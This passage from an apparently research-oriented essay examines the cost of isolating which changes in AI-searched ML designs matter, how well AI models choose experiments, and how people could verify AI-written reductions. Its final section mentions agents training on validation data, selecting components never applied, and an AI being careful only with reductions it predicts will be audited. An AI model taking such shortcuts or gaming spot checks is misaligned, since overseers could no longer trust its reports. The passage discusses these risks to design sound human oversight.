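Researchers' time is much scarcer than money at this scale. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use, 18 GPU-hours cost $45. The main comparison by Chen and colleagues consisted of 117 searches with about 9,500 experiments in total. A researcher who spent a week on each of the 117 winning programs would need more than two years.

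Compute is also a problem for large models. A run like those of the 8-billion-parameter Canon models costs roughly $100,000, so the same 110 test runs would cost $11 million at that scale. Developers will therefore have to do most tests in smaller models and accept that some results won't hold in larger ones.

Results from short training runs may also not hold in longer ones. Chen and colleagues retrained six winning programs for an hour instead of 10 minutes. After half an hour, one had reached the baseline's quality with 43% fewer training tokens, but it fell behind at about 51 minutes and finished at 0.9478 bits per byte, clearly worse than the baseline's 0.9295. Its learning rate had dropped to a minimum after about 27 minutes, which probably held it back. A reduction based on 10-minute runs could have correctly identified what made this program win and still been a poor guide to longer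 training.

### Can AI systems do the reductions?

If human attention is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to let AI systems run the tests. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models choose experiments, which is much of what a reduction requires. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model's own coding skill mattered little. Each attempt had 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip. For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and computing limit. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the baseline for that problem.

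Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

These figures make AI reductions look affordable, but models were worse than the experts at testing which changes matter, the most important part here. In the attempts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results vary between runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts also usually tested one change per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several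 training runs into one experiment. An AI system with these habits could easily mistake noise for a change that matters, though clear instructions might correct the habits.

Some search systems already prompt an AI analyst for something like a reduction. *AgentFold* (2026) presents an agent-based search for protein-folding models, with instructions to list essential and redundant components and to base causal claims on ablation comparisons. Xu and colleagues gave their analyst a similar task, but no removal tests to work from. Having the agent run the missing tests is better. One of the simplest search methods that Chen and colleagues tried includes a request for follow-up experiments to separate the effects of combined edits. It ranked second overall with both of the language models they used, so a search can include this request and still perform well.

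AI systems will probably be better at finding which changes matter than at explaining why. Insertion and removal tests have a clear score, the loss. To explain a change, a researcher first has to decide what to measure, as Allen-Zhu did by inventing synthetic tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts, unlike Claude, had known the scoring method.

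The benchmark also doesn't test whether models can pick problems worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something closer to this by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. People may therefore need to keep deciding which designs and explanations deserve a closer look.

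### What people would have to check

Checking a reduction takes much less work than finding one. To confirm that a short list of changes accounts for a design's gain, someone has to train the baseline, the full design and the reduced design. With five runs of each, that takes 15 runs, compared with 110 to find the reduction. The comparison also reveals omissions, because a reduced design that lacks an important change will perform worse than the full design. People who control the comparison don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the list.

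They would still have to check several things that the comparison takes for granted:

- Does the code contain only the listed changes, and do they all run? In Li's experiments, agents had selected components that the program never applied.
- Is the baseline a strong one? Squared ReLU looks important next to plain ReLU and much less so next to gated units.
- Did the system follow the rules? When Jaffe and Sherburn looked for forbidden shortcuts, the most common was training on the data reserved for validation. They found none in the final submissions of the newest models, but they had designed their tasks and instructions to discourage cheating.
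- Did the tests measure everything that matters? A change can leave the loss alone and still affect how much reasoning a model does without writing it down.
- Does the explanation predict something that could turn out to be false? A list of changes can be right while the reasons beside it are wrong.

With thousands of reductions, people could check only a sample. If one in 20 were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have a $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$ chance of including at least one wrong reduction. The AI system must not be able to predict which reductions people will check, or it could be careful only with those. Sampling also tends to miss rare errors. If one reduction in 1,000 were dangerously wrong, the same sample would have a 6% chance of including it, so any design meant for a widely used model needs its own check.
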